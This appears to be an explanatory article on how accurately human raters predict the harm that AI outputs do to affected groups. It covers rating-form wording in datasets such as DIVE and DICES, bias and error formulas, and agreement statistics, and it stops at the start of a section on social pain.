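# How accurately human raters predict the harm AI outputs do to other people

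## What raters are asked when they judge harm to other people

Raters, whom many papers call "annotators", judge how harmful, offensive or unsafe a piece of content is. AI developers collect these harm ratings on chatbot replies, generated images and online comments, and use them to decide what their systems may produce. A rater gives a direct rating by reporting their own reaction, and a vicarious rating by estimating how somebody else would react. Because a vicarious rating is a prediction, researchers can check it by asking the affected group, meaning the people whose reaction the rater was trying to predict. To do this, they need to know which kind of rating the rater gave, but rating forms often leave that unclear.

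### How a rating becomes a label

A developer usually gathers items, often ones that testers wrote to provoke a bad answer, shows each item to a few raters with instructions, and combines their ratings into one label. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images. They note that safety evaluations often have only three to five ratings per item, which the evaluators average into a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

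Suppose five raters score a reply 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the developer treats an average of 2 or more as unsafe. The average is 1.4, so the reply is labelled safe in the dataset. If the people the reply describes would have given it an average of 2.6, the label is wrong for the purpose of protecting them, and nothing in the dataset shows the mistake. Hiring more raters from the same pool won't help if they all misjudge the reply in the same way.

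Developers then use the labels to train chatbots to give fewer replies like the ones marked unsafe. They also use the labels to test finished systems and to build safety classifiers, which are programs that score new text or images automatically. One such classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a piece of text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Its first model was trained on 100,000 comments with ten annotations each, according to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021). *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores the service returns do not correspond to rater agreement, so a score of 0.6 on a new comment doesn't mean that six in ten people would call it toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes the score that way,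 but its description fits the training labels at most.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training text for language models in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Using Perspective for both is a problem because the evaluation can repeat the filter's errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, for example, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a developer filters out such sentences, trains a model on the remaining text and then evaluates the model with Perspective, a model that has learned to avoid the subject will score well for doing so. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the models and datasets built with it will stay in use.

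### Four questions about one reply

Suppose a user tells a workplace chatbot that a Korean American accountant is joining the team and asks for a line to introduce her. The chatbot suggests saying that she'll be brilliant with numbers, as Asians usually are. A white rater judging this reply could be answering any of four questions, and he might answer them as follows.

| Question | His answer | What would show that he is wrong |
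|---|---|---|
| Does this harm me? | Not at all | Very little, since he knows his own reaction best |
| Would it harm people in general? | Slightly | The average reaction of a broad sample of people |
| Would it harm Asian Americans? | Quite a lot | The average direct rating among Asian Americans |
| Does it break a written rule against inciting hatred? | No | The text of the rule, as the people who wrote it apply it |

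His four answers are consistent. The line doesn't bother him because it isn't about him. He expects most readers to take it as a clumsy compliment, but he expects Asian Americans to mind it more, because they have heard it before and it attributes the accountant's skill to her ancestry. He says it doesn't break the developer's rule because a clumsy compliment doesn't incite hatred. If the rule instead forbade generalisations about ethnic groups, only his last answer would change, from no to yes.

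The group mean, which is the average direct rating in the affected group, can differ greatly from the reaction of people in general. For example, if one reader in ten belongs to the group, and members rate the reply at 3 on the 0-to-4 scale while everyone else rates it at 0.5, the average over all readers is 0.75. A rater who predicts 0.75 for "people in general" is exactly right, but a developer who relies on that prediction will still not know how the group rates the reply.

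Raters can also disagree because they are answering for different people. If one rater answers for himself and a colleague answers for Asian Americans, they will label the reply differently even though they agree about how everyone would react. Their disagreement doesn't mean that one is more sensitive than the other.

### The wording on real rating forms

DIVE is unusual in asking raters separately for their own reaction (a direct rating) and their prediction of other people's reactions (a vicarious rating). Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters to judge 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They report the two questions as "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?"

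In the fuller wording in the paper's appendix, raters are asked "How harmful or offensive do you find this image?" and then how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it. This version is harder to interpret. It combines harm and offence in one number, so a rater who finds an image offensive but harmless cannot report that. And "any other people" could mean people on average or anybody at all, including the most upset viewer the rater can imagine. These two readings can produce very different scores, and only the first can be checked against an average.

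Raters' written comments suggest that they decide for themselves who the "others" are. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments from the same rating task. One rater wrote "maybe africans will get offended" about an image in which everyone was Black. Another worried about women who had experienced sexual harassment at work, and another about people who had lived through the September 11 attacks. The form named none of these groups. Two raters answering the question about "others" may have quite different people in mind, so it is unclear whose reaction should count as the right answer.

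When Rastogi and colleagues needed one harm score per rater, they took the larger of the rater's two scores, one for harm to the rater and one for harm to others. Raters on average gave higher scores for others, so the combined score will often be a prediction about other people, even though it looks like a plain judgement of the image.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings for chatbot conversations. They computed each rater's overall safety rating from answers to a series of narrower questions about the chatbot's last reply, each with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". A single "Yes" made the rater's overall judgement unsafe. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models can predict the way groups of people answer questions, presents a DICES item with the question "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall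 for any reason?", but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues list no such question on their form.

The narrower questions are of several kinds:

- For harmful content, raters judged whether the conversation "could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm" to people or animals. This is a prediction, though it concerns what might happen and not how anyone would feel.
- For unfair bias, they judged whether it incites hatred against a person or group. A rater could answer from the words alone or by guessing at their effect on an audience.
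- For misinformation, they judged whether it contains theories that are demonstrably false or outdated, which is a matter of fact.
- For political affiliation and policy violations, they checked for things such as taking up controversial topics or promoting brands and celebrities. These are rules about what a chatbot should do, and nobody needs to be hurt for a reply to break them.

A reply that promotes a brand and a reply that helps someone injure a neighbour can both be labelled "unsafe". A researcher who wants to compare predicted with actual harm would have to use the separate answers, which the dataset includes.

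Aroyo and colleagues also compared the majority label from their raters with labels from in-house trust and safety experts on 350 conversations. The labels disagreed on 34% of the conversations: the experts said unsafe and the raters said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. The raters may have been too lenient, or the experts, who write the rating guidelines, may have been applying rules while the raters went by their own sense of harm. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and neither set of labels records how an affected group reacted.

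In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave raters Perspective's standard template, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic". None of these options mentions other people, but a rater who follows the definition has to predict whether the comment is likely to make others leave.

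Versions of the toxicity question differ in who might leave the discussion. The public definition, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, has "someone" in place of "people". Slides from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, have "likely to make you leave a discussion?", and the 2021 Twitter study used "may make you leave". These differences can reverse the answer. Suppose a comment would drive away 5% of readers, each deciding independently. For 95 raters in 100, it would not make "you" leave. But in a discussion with 100 readers, the chance that at least one of them leaves is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the comment is almost certain to make "someone" leave. For "people", the answer depends on how many people the rater thinks the word means.

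Raters could also label something "toxic" without predicting how readers would react. Hartmann and colleagues found that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood that readers will leave, while the instructions to raters accepted either one. A "toxic" label therefore doesn't show whether the rater disliked the tone or expected readers to leave.

The link between toxicity and leaving is disputed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger reply trees than others. These findings are good evidence against the idea that toxic comments drive readers away in general, but weaker evidence about the people a comment attacks. If a few targets leave while many onlookers stay to argue, total activity can rise,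 and an average over all users would hide the departures.

### Offence, hurt feelings, lasting harm and hate speech

Besides knowing which people to consider, a rater has to know whether to predict offence, hurt feelings or lasting harm. Offence is moral outrage or disgust. Hurt feelings are pain, such as sadness, fear or humiliation, and can occur without outrage. For example, a blunt but accurate answer about a poor medical prognosis may devastate someone who has no complaint about the chatbot. Lasting harm is damage that persists, such as trauma, an injury or a lost job.

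In the comments that Wang and colleagues collected, raters made these distinctions although the form did not include them. One rater called an image of emaciated people "more sad than harmful". Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent content, but the next largest share concerned images that the raters had marked as not harmful. Other raters wrote about images setting off post-traumatic stress in people who had been through similar events, which is a prediction of lasting harm. A score that a rater gives seconds after seeing an image can't show whether that prediction is right, even when the rater belongs to the affected group.

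Hate speech is a category of content. The United Nations definition covers language that attacks or demeans a person or group because of who they are. Toxicity is broader and looser, since a comment can be rude to someone without referring to a group.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that whether a statement is hate speech doesn't depend on whether a particular reader takes offence. Offence, they say, is an individual reaction to something that matters to the person, so an American is more likely than a European to be offended by the burning of a US flag. Sexism and racism rest on stereotypes, which are beliefs that a culture shares, so researchers can catalogue the stereotypes of a given time and place without asking how anyone feels about them. On this view, a statement that carries such a stereotype is hate speech even if the person reading it doesn't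 mind.

Their best examples are stereotypes that sound kind, such as the claim that women need to be protected. Many readers, including many women, might not find it offensive, but it still treats women as weaker. They also cite the belief that Asians are high achievers, so the line about the accountant would qualify even if she laughed at it. They recommend that researchers label offence and hate separately, and that raters judging hate be asked whether a text refers to stereotypes about a group.

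The argument persuasively separates offence from hate speech, but it is less persuasive as a complete definition of hate speech. If any stereotype is enough, the chatbot's awkward compliment is hate speech, which it would not be under many written rules, including the DICES question about inciting hatred. It is also unclear who decides what a culture's norms are. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the borders are fuzzy and shift over time, and that researchers have to work them out with the communities involved. Members of the affected group would then be consulted because their experience may help them recognise stereotypes that others miss, not because of how upset they feel. Cercas Curry and colleagues also concede that membership alone doesn't guarantee that insight.

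The group mean is the right benchmark for raters' answers to only some questions. If a rater predicts that Asian Americans would be offended by a reply, researchers can check the prediction against the average offence that Asian Americans report. If the rater says that the reply is hate speech, a low average doesn't refute it, because the rater made no claim about how anyone would feel. Testing a claim about lasting harm requires evidence from later on, and testing a claim about rule-breaking requires the rule. When raters are asked how "harmful or offensive" something is, they can answer about either, so a gap between their scores and the group's may be partly due to the two sides understanding the question differently.

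## How to measure whether a rater over- or underpredicts

To find out whether raters predict too little or too much harm, a researcher subtracts the affected group's own average rating (the group mean) from the raters' average prediction. A negative result means the raters underpredicted the harm, and a positive one means they overpredicted it.

### The procedure step by step

Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, followed this procedure with 120 online comments. Half of the comments had women as their potential victims and half had men, and they ranged from friendly to abusive. The study had four steps:

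1. Define the affected group. Duan and colleagues chose women and men in the United States, and recruited both through Prolific, a website where researchers hire paid participants.
2. Collect direct ratings from the group. In total, 274 women and 272 men each judged 24 comments on five levels, from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Every comment received at least 50 ratings from women and 50 from men. The share of women who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" became the group mean for women.
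3. Collect predictions from other people. Another 258 participants, none of whom had given direct ratings, estimated what percentage of women, of men or of each would choose "toxic" or "very toxic". They read the same definitions of toxicity as the direct raters.
4. Subtract the group mean from the average prediction. If 60% of women rate a comment toxic and the predictions average 45%, the bias is −15 percentage points, or −0.15.

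Using separate people for the predictions matters because a rater who has just reported their own reaction may start from it when predicting other people's. A group member who did both would also be partly predicting their own answer.

The two sets of answers also have to be on the same scale. Suppose the researcher asked the predictors to say yes or no to whether women would find a comment toxic. If 60% of women do, well-informed raters will all say yes. Their average prediction is then 1.0, so they seem to overpredict by 0.4 although none of them made a mistake. On a comment that 40% of women find toxic, the same raters would all say no and seem to underpredict by 0.4. Asking what percentage of women would find the comment toxic avoids this problem. It also lets raters say that the group is divided. Duan and colleagues point out that raters can't do this when a form asks for one rating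 on behalf of the whole group.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, extended the study to non-binary people and wrote the benchmark as a formula:

f∗(x,g) = E[Yₕ(x)]

Here x is the item, g is the affected group, h is a randomly chosen member of it, and Yₕ(x) is that member's direct rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the average over all members. If the rating is a yes or a no, f∗(x,g) is the share of the group that would say yes. Measuring f∗(x,g) exactly would require asking every member, so researchers estimate it from a sample. The bias is the average prediction minus f∗(x,g).

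Averaging the bias over many items can hide large errors. Suppose 90% of a group find one comment toxic and raters predict 70%, while 10% find another comment toxic and raters predict 30%. The average bias is zero, yet both predictions are off by 20 points. Duan and colleagues saw this kind of pattern when people underpredicted toxicity for toxic comments and overpredicted it for healthy ones. Reporting the bias separately for items with low and high group means is therefore safer.

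This pattern doesn't have to reflect what raters believe about the group. If a rater has no idea what women think, a guess near the middle of the scale is reasonable, and it will be too low for the worst comments and too high for the mildest. Careless answers have a similar effect, because if the true share is 2%, nearly all wrong answers are too high. Weisberg argues in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* that people's wrong guesses at the size of minority groups are not enough to show racism or fear, because ordinary habits in estimating proportions may explain them. For harm predictions, one stronger test is to have the same raters predict the reactions of several groups to comparable items. If they pull every group's score towards the middle by the same amount, their view of any one group is probably not the cause.

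### Why a rater's own reaction is the wrong benchmark

Some datasets contain raters' own reactions and their predictions for others, but no ratings from the people the predictions are about, so they can't show whether raters over- or underpredict. For example, Rastogi and colleagues' raters on average gave images higher harm scores for other people than for themselves, but that difference alone doesn't show that they exaggerated the harm to others.

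A rater's over- or underprediction is the difference between his prediction for a group and the group's actual average score, not the difference between his prediction and his own score. Suppose Asian Americans give the chatbot's line about the Korean American accountant an average of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A white rater scores it 0 for himself and predicts 2.5 for Asian Americans. His two answers are 2.5 points apart, but his prediction is only 0.5 too low. If he had assumed that Asian Americans would react as he did, his two answers would match, but his prediction would be 3 points too low.

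His own reaction is still worth recording, because it can help to explain his error. Psychologists who study how well people read each other's feelings use a method called the Truth and Bias Model for this. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* applied it to couples, comparing what people thought their partner felt during each 30 seconds of a discussion with what the partner reported. Adapted to harm ratings, the model is

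prediction − m = b₀ + b₁ × (group mean for the item − m) + b₂ × (rater's own rating − m)

where m is the average of the group means over all items. The coefficient b₁ measures tracking, or how far predictions rise and fall with the group's reactions. The coefficient b₂ measures projection, or how far they follow the rater's own. The constant b₀ is the bias that remains once the model has allowed for projection.

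A rater can track the group means perfectly and still be biased. If the means for three replies are 1, 2 and 3, a rater who predicts 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 is always half a point too low, but their predictions correlate perfectly with the means. Correlation therefore can't show the direction of a rater's error either. Another rater who predicts 2 every time has no bias on average but can't tell the replies apart.

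Projection can also produce bias by itself. If raters' own scores average 1 point below m and b₂ is 0.3, their predictions will average 0.3 points too low even when b₀ is zero. We can measure this bias by simple subtraction and use the model to trace it to projection.

*Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* used the same model in a design closer to content rating. Observers watched other people's conversations and judged how the participants had experienced them. The researchers then compared those judgments with the participants' own earlier reports.

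### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Developers average several ratings, hoping the errors will cancel, and Amin and colleagues calculated how well this can work. Their formula gives the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the combined prediction and the group mean.

Each rater's prediction is the group mean, plus the bias μ that raters have on average, plus a personal error r that averages zero. When we average k raters' predictions, the error is μ plus the average of their k personal errors. The expected squared error is μ² plus the variance of that average personal error. The cross term is zero because the personal errors average zero.

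The variance of the average depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Let V be the variance of one rater's personal error and γ the correlation between two raters' personal errors. Adding up k errors gives k variances of size V and k(k − 1) covariances of size γV. Dividing the total by k² gives

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

and so

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term contains k, so it is the only one that shrinks when a developer hires more raters.

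If a comment has a group mean of 0.60 and an average prediction of 0.45, the bias is −0.15, so μ² is 0.0225. If V is 0.04 and γ is 0.2, the term γV is 0.008 and the last term is 0.032 divided by k.

| Raters | Bias squared | Shared error, γV | Error that averaging reduces | MSE | Square root of MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0.0320 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0.0064 | 0.0369 | 0.19 |
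| 20 | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0.0016 | 0.0321 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0305 | 0.17 |

Going from one rater to five removes about 40% of the squared error. Adding more raters, however many, removes at most about 17% of the rest. With unlimited raters, almost three quarters of the remaining error is bias. Five unbiased raters would have an MSE of 0.0144, less than half that of an unlimited number of biased raters.

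The average of direct yes-or-no ratings from randomly chosen members of the group has no bias, and its squared error is f∗(1 − f∗)/n for n members. With a group mean of 0.60, that is 0.24/n, or 0.03 for eight members. Eight people from the group would therefore do slightly better than an unlimited number of these predictors. With only one or two people, predictions do better, since a single prediction has a squared error of 0.0625, compared with 0.24 for a single yes-or-no rating.

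The shared error γV is harder to measure than it looks from the formula. Amin and colleagues attribute it to culture, media and norms that raters have in common. Suppose a developer collects all its predictions in a week when the news is full of attacks on a group, and this raises every rater's estimate. The developer couldn't distinguish this temporary increase from bias without predictions from other weeks or other sources of raters. Both Duan and colleagues and Amin and colleagues estimated the error for different values of k by drawing 1,000 random samples from the predictions they had collected. This method works well for showing how fast the error falls as k grows, but it can't separate bias from an error that the whole pool shares, because every sample contains both.

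The same formula applies to any source of predictions, and Amin and colleagues used it mainly to compare people with language models.

### Missed harm, amplified harm and yes/no labels

Many datasets contain only a "toxic" or "not toxic" label from each side, so there are no percentages to subtract. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of social media posts about eight identity groups, sorts the disagreements between such labels into two kinds. Missed harm occurs when in-group raters, who belong to the group a post targets, find it harmful and out-group raters don't, and amplified harm is the reverse.

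These names suggest that one side has made a mistake, but with few raters much of the disagreement can be luck. Suppose two groups are identical, and every member of both has a 30% chance of calling a given post toxic. A researcher takes three raters from each group and labels the post by majority vote. The chance that at least two of three say "toxic" is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The two labels differ when only one group's majority says "toxic", which happens with probability 2 × 0.216 × 0.784, or about 34%. Half of those cases count as missed harm and half as amplified harm, even though the groups have the same opinions.

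Labels improve slowly as more raters are added. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommends five ratings per comment as a good balance between cost and accuracy, but warns that no combined label will fit every demographic group. With five raters from each of the identical groups, the groups' labels would still differ on 27% of posts, and with eleven raters from each, they would differ on 14%.

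Suvarna and colleagues collected three in-group and three out-group ratings per post and found that the two groups disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Chance alone would produce some disagreement, at a rate that depends on how divided people are about each post. The 27.5% therefore can't be compared directly with the 34% in the example or used to measure how badly out-group raters misjudge harm. The in-group ratings are also a somewhat uncertain benchmark, because all raters were asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group. In-group raters may have been predicting other members' reactions as well as reporting their own.

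Only a difference between the counts of missed harm and amplified harm shows whether out-group raters over- or underpredict. In 1,000 posts rated by the identical groups, about 169 would show missed harm and 169 amplified harm. If the counts were 240 and 98 instead, the total number of disagreements would be the same, but out-group raters would have labelled 142 fewer posts toxic than in-group raters did.

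The comparison works only if the panels are the same size. If the researcher draws three in-group raters and eleven out-group raters from the identical groups, the larger panel will return a "toxic" majority less often, because a minority view is less likely to become the majority by chance. Missed harm would appear on about 20% of posts and amplified harm on about 6%, and the out-group would look insensitive only because its panel was larger.

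Converting scale scores to yes-or-no labels also discards the size of the difference between raters. Suvarna and colleagues' raters used a scale from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. If in-group raters average 3.1 on a post and out-group raters average 2.9, the post counts as missed harm, although the scores differ by only 0.2 points. If the averages are 5.0 and 3.2, both groups' labels are "toxic", although the out-group's score is 1.8 points lower. Where the original scores exist, subtracting them is better than comparing labels.

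A researcher can shuffle group labels among raters to check whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure how much raters agree within their own group and divide it by how much they agree with everyone else. A result above 1 suggests that the group has a distinct view. They then randomly reassign the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. They keep each rater's ratings together when they shuffle, because a person who is strict about one post is likely to be strict about others.

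The ratio doesn't show which group gives higher harm scores, but the same shuffling would work with a measure that does, such as the amplified-harm rate minus the missed-harm rate.

### Why kappa does not show direction

Papers on rating often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is

κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and p꜀ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yes and no answers but scattered them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

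The following table compares the labels of an in-group panel and an out-group panel on 100 chatbot replies in three invented cases.

| | Out-group underpredicts | Out-group overpredicts | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both say harmless | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed harm | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Amplified harm | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Agreement | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

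Kappa is the same whether the out-group underpredicts harm or overpredicts it. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) gives a version of the formula for tables like this one, and swapping the two kinds of disagreement doesn't change its value. In this example, the biased panels get a slightly higher kappa than the unbiased ones, so a developer who chose raters by kappa would have a small reason to prefer the biased panels.

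Kappa can also change a great deal while the disagreements stay the same. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets disagreed on seven dogs, six in one direction and one in the other. They agreed on the other 88%, but their kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all the dogs. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the cases the vets agreed on were split almost evenly between passes and fails, kappa rose to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements. Safety datasets in which nearly every reply is harmless will tend to produce low kappas for the same reason.

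McNemar's test is a better tool for direction. If b is the number of items with missed harm and c the number with amplified harm, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the underpredicting out-group in the table, the statistic is 20²/30, or 13.3. A value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if both kinds of disagreement were equally likely. Squaring removes the sign, so the researcher must also check which count is larger. Silveira and Siqueira rank the statistic among the poorest measures of agreement because it ignores the items on which raters agree, but those items aren't needed to determine which way they disagree.

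Medical researchers sometimes report both how well two groups' answers agree and which group reports more. *A self administered reliable questionnaire to assess lower bowel symptoms* used kappa to measure how well patients' and doctors' answers matched, and McNemar's test to check which group reported symptoms more often. McNemar's test treats items as independent, which is a weakness for harm ratings because the same few raters may have labelled hundreds of items. Shuffling the raters deals with this problem.

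### Testing the group mean itself

All of these methods treat the group's ratings as correct, so an error in those ratings will look like an error by the predictors.

The most obvious risk is a small sample. In Amin and colleagues' data, about 55 women directly rated each comment, but only about 15 non-binary people did, as they were harder to recruit. For a comment with a true group mean of 0.60, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 55 raters and 25 points with 15. A bias of −0.15 on a single comment could be sampling error in the smaller group. Averaging over many comments makes the estimate of bias more precise, but by less than the number of comments suggests, because each person rated 24 of them.

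A small sample also makes predictors look less accurate than they are. With 15 direct raters, sampling error adds 0.016 to the measured MSE, so the five raters in the worked example would appear to have an MSE of 0.053 instead of 0.037. Subtracting the 0.016 corrects this.

Sampling error can also create a false pattern when a researcher uses the same ratings both to sort comments into toxic and healthy groups and to benchmark the predictions. Some comments will be classed as toxic because the sampled raters happened to be harsh, so predictions for the toxic group will look too low. Predictions for the healthy group will look too high for the opposite reason. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the direct raters to sort the comments and the other half to measure the bias. Without this split, the effect should be modest with 50 or more raters per comment, as Duan and colleagues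 had, but it could be considerable with 15.

A large sample can still contain the wrong mix of people. Amin and colleagues treat a group as a set of smaller communities, so the group mean is the average of the community means, weighted by each community's share of the group. Suppose half of a group is over 50, and 80% of the older people but only 40% of the younger people find a comment toxic. The group mean is 0.60. If four fifths of the people in the sample are young, the sample's average will be close to 0.48 however many people take part, and a rater who correctly predicts 0.60 will seem to overpredict by 0.12. Amin and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why predictors go wrong when they picture an unrepresentative part of a group, but it applies equally to researchers who recruit an unrepresentative sample. If the researcher knows the true shares, weighting the answers by age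 fixes the problem in this example, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Even an accurate average doesn't show how much the members of a group differ. A mean of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 could come from a group in which everyone is mildly bothered, or from one in which half are unaffected and half are badly hurt. A prediction of 2 is right in both cases. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a group's combined score hides the range of views within it and the experiences of people who belong to several groups at once. A developer who cares most about the people who are badly hurt should ask predictors what share of the group would choose each point on the scale, then compare their answers with the actual shares.

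Direct raters and predictors may also use the scale differently. If members of the group reserve 4 for threats of violence and predictors give it to any slur, their ratings will differ even when they agree about how upsetting a post is. Defining each point on the scale in words, as Duan and colleagues did, helps. Researchers can also have everyone directly rate a few posts that have nothing to do with the group, such as an ordinary insult between strangers. A consistent difference on those posts would suggest that direct raters and predictors use the scale differently or differ in general sensitivity, not that predictors misjudge the group.

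Another way to avoid the scale is to show raters two posts at a time and ask which is more toxic. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) recommends such comparisons over majority votes. Comparisons are useful for ordering posts, but a rater who thinks every post is half as harmful as it is will produce the same order as one who is right. They can show over- or underprediction only if the researcher already knows the group mean for some of the posts.

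Finally, what people report may differ from how they react. *Reconceptualizing Emotion Recognition Ability* describes the same difficulty in tests of reading facial expressions. The correct answer could be what the person felt, what experts say or what most people in a culture say, and the choice affects who counts as accurate. Jussim, a social psychologist, reviewed the standards researchers use to judge people's beliefs about others and found that self-reports, like all the alternatives, have strengths and weaknesses. Self-reports are still the most direct measure of hurt feelings. But a participant who is paid to rate 24 comments in a row, knowing that strangers wrote them to other strangers, may feel less hurt than someone who receives one of them personally.

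The sample may also be missing the people who would be hurt most. Suvarna and colleagues warned participants about the content before they started, and people who expect such posts to be painful can decline. If many do, the group mean will be too low, and raters who correctly predict the whole group's reaction will seem to overpredict it. Recording how many people in each group decline or stop partway would at least show where this is likely.

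## Why calm raters may underestimate another person's hurt

A rater who scores insults is usually calmer than someone who receives one. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that calm people underestimate how much a strong feeling changes what a person thinks, wants and does. Psychologists call this error and its reverse the hot-cold empathy gap. A "hot" state can be pain, fear, hunger, craving or embarrassment, and a "cold" state is the absence of such feelings.

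*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which researchers gave coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants and asked everyone about prices. Owners, who disliked the thought of losing their mug, wanted $5.78 on average to sell it, but people without one guessed that owners would want $4.18. Buyers would pay $1.69, but owners guessed $3.30. Each group's guess was too close to its own price. Similarly, a calm rater may predict too little hurt, and an upset rater may predict too much for people who don't mind.

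Van Boven and colleagues attribute the gap to how little people know about how their own emotions work. Fear or anger changes what a person notices, how near a threat seems and how they interpret an ambiguous remark. People have little insight into these changes even as they happen, so they can hardly imagine them in advance. However, most of this research measured choices, prices and attitudes. When people forecast how intense a feeling will be, they often overestimate it (the impact bias).

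### Two steps, and an error at either one

According to Van Boven and colleagues, people predict someone else's reaction by first imagining how they would react in that person's place, then adjusting for how they think the person differs from them.

We can write the model in the same terms as the bias in a harm rating. Let s be how strongly a rater would really react in the group's place, and ŝ how strongly he imagines he would. Let d be the real difference between the group mean and s, and d̂ the difference he believes exists. The group mean is s + d and his prediction is ŝ + d̂, so

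bias = (ŝ − s) + (d̂ − d)

Suppose the group mean for the chatbot's line about the Korean American accountant is 3 on the scale from 0 to 4. If a new colleague introduced the white rater with a stereotype about his own ancestry, he would feel 2.5, but at his desk he imagines he would feel only 1.5. He correctly believes that Asian Americans would mind the line 0.5 more than he would, so he predicts 2. His error of −1 comes entirely from misjudging his own reaction.

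He could also arrive at 2 by correctly imagining his own reaction as 2.5, then subtracting 0.5 because he assumes that Asian Americans are used to such remarks. Beliefs that some groups feel less pain would affect this adjustment. He could even reach the right answer, 3, by imagining 1.5 and adding 1.5, because the two mistakes cancel.

The rating forms described earlier don't record enough to tell these cases apart. A rater who reports his own reaction to the line answers 0 because the line isn't about him, but the model concerns how he imagines he would react if it were. To find the source of an error, researchers should add a third question, such as "How would you feel if this reply described you?"

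One experiment that Van Boven and colleagues review comes close to measuring both errors. Participants said whether they would dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for $5. Some faced a real choice, and others in the same room only imagined it. Everyone also predicted what another person facing the real choice would do.

| | Would dance themselves | Predicted for someone else |
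|---|---|---|
| Facing a real choice | 8% | 31% |
| Imagining the choice | 31% | 36% |

Only 8% of the people with a real choice agreed to dance, so both groups greatly underestimated how much embarrassment would deter others. The people who only imagined the choice overestimated their own willingness by 23 percentage points, then added 5 more when predicting what others would do. Those with a real choice knew how reluctant they were but assumed that others were much bolder, which accounts for their whole error of 23 points. Facing a real choice corrected people's view of themselves but widened the gap they assumed between themselves and others, so their predictions about others improved by only 5 points.

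There is good evidence that people imagine themselves in the other person's place. When participants read about three hikers stranded in Alaska without food, 79% said they had mentally changed places with them. Participants also did this, though somewhat less, when they could not have the experience themselves, such as when women read about a man with testicular cancer or men read about a woman whose baby nearly died during birth. About half of the participants thought they had been through something similar, citing examples like a serious flu and a professor's unfair grading. People who rely on such comparisons could easily start from too low an estimate of the other person's hurt.

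In another experiment, the researchers questioned visitors to a campus gym either just before or just after exercise. Of those asked before, 57% thought that lost hikers would find thirst more unpleasant than hunger, compared with 88% of those asked after. Their answers about themselves showed a similar difference, 61% compared with 92%. In a statistical model, exercise affected people's predictions for the hikers only through their predictions for themselves. This fits the two steps but doesn't prove their order, because each person answered both questions in one survey and may have made the second answer agree with the first.

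People also rely less on their own state when judging someone who seems different from them. Van Boven and colleagues describe a study in which participants ate salty snacks with or without water and then judged how a lost hiker would feel. When the hiker shared their politics, 71% of the thirsty participants and 20% of the others thought that thirst would be the worst part. When the hiker had opposing politics, the figures were 37% and 25%. A rater who sees the affected group as unlike himself may therefore make little use of his own feelings, accurate or not.

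### Experiments on social pain

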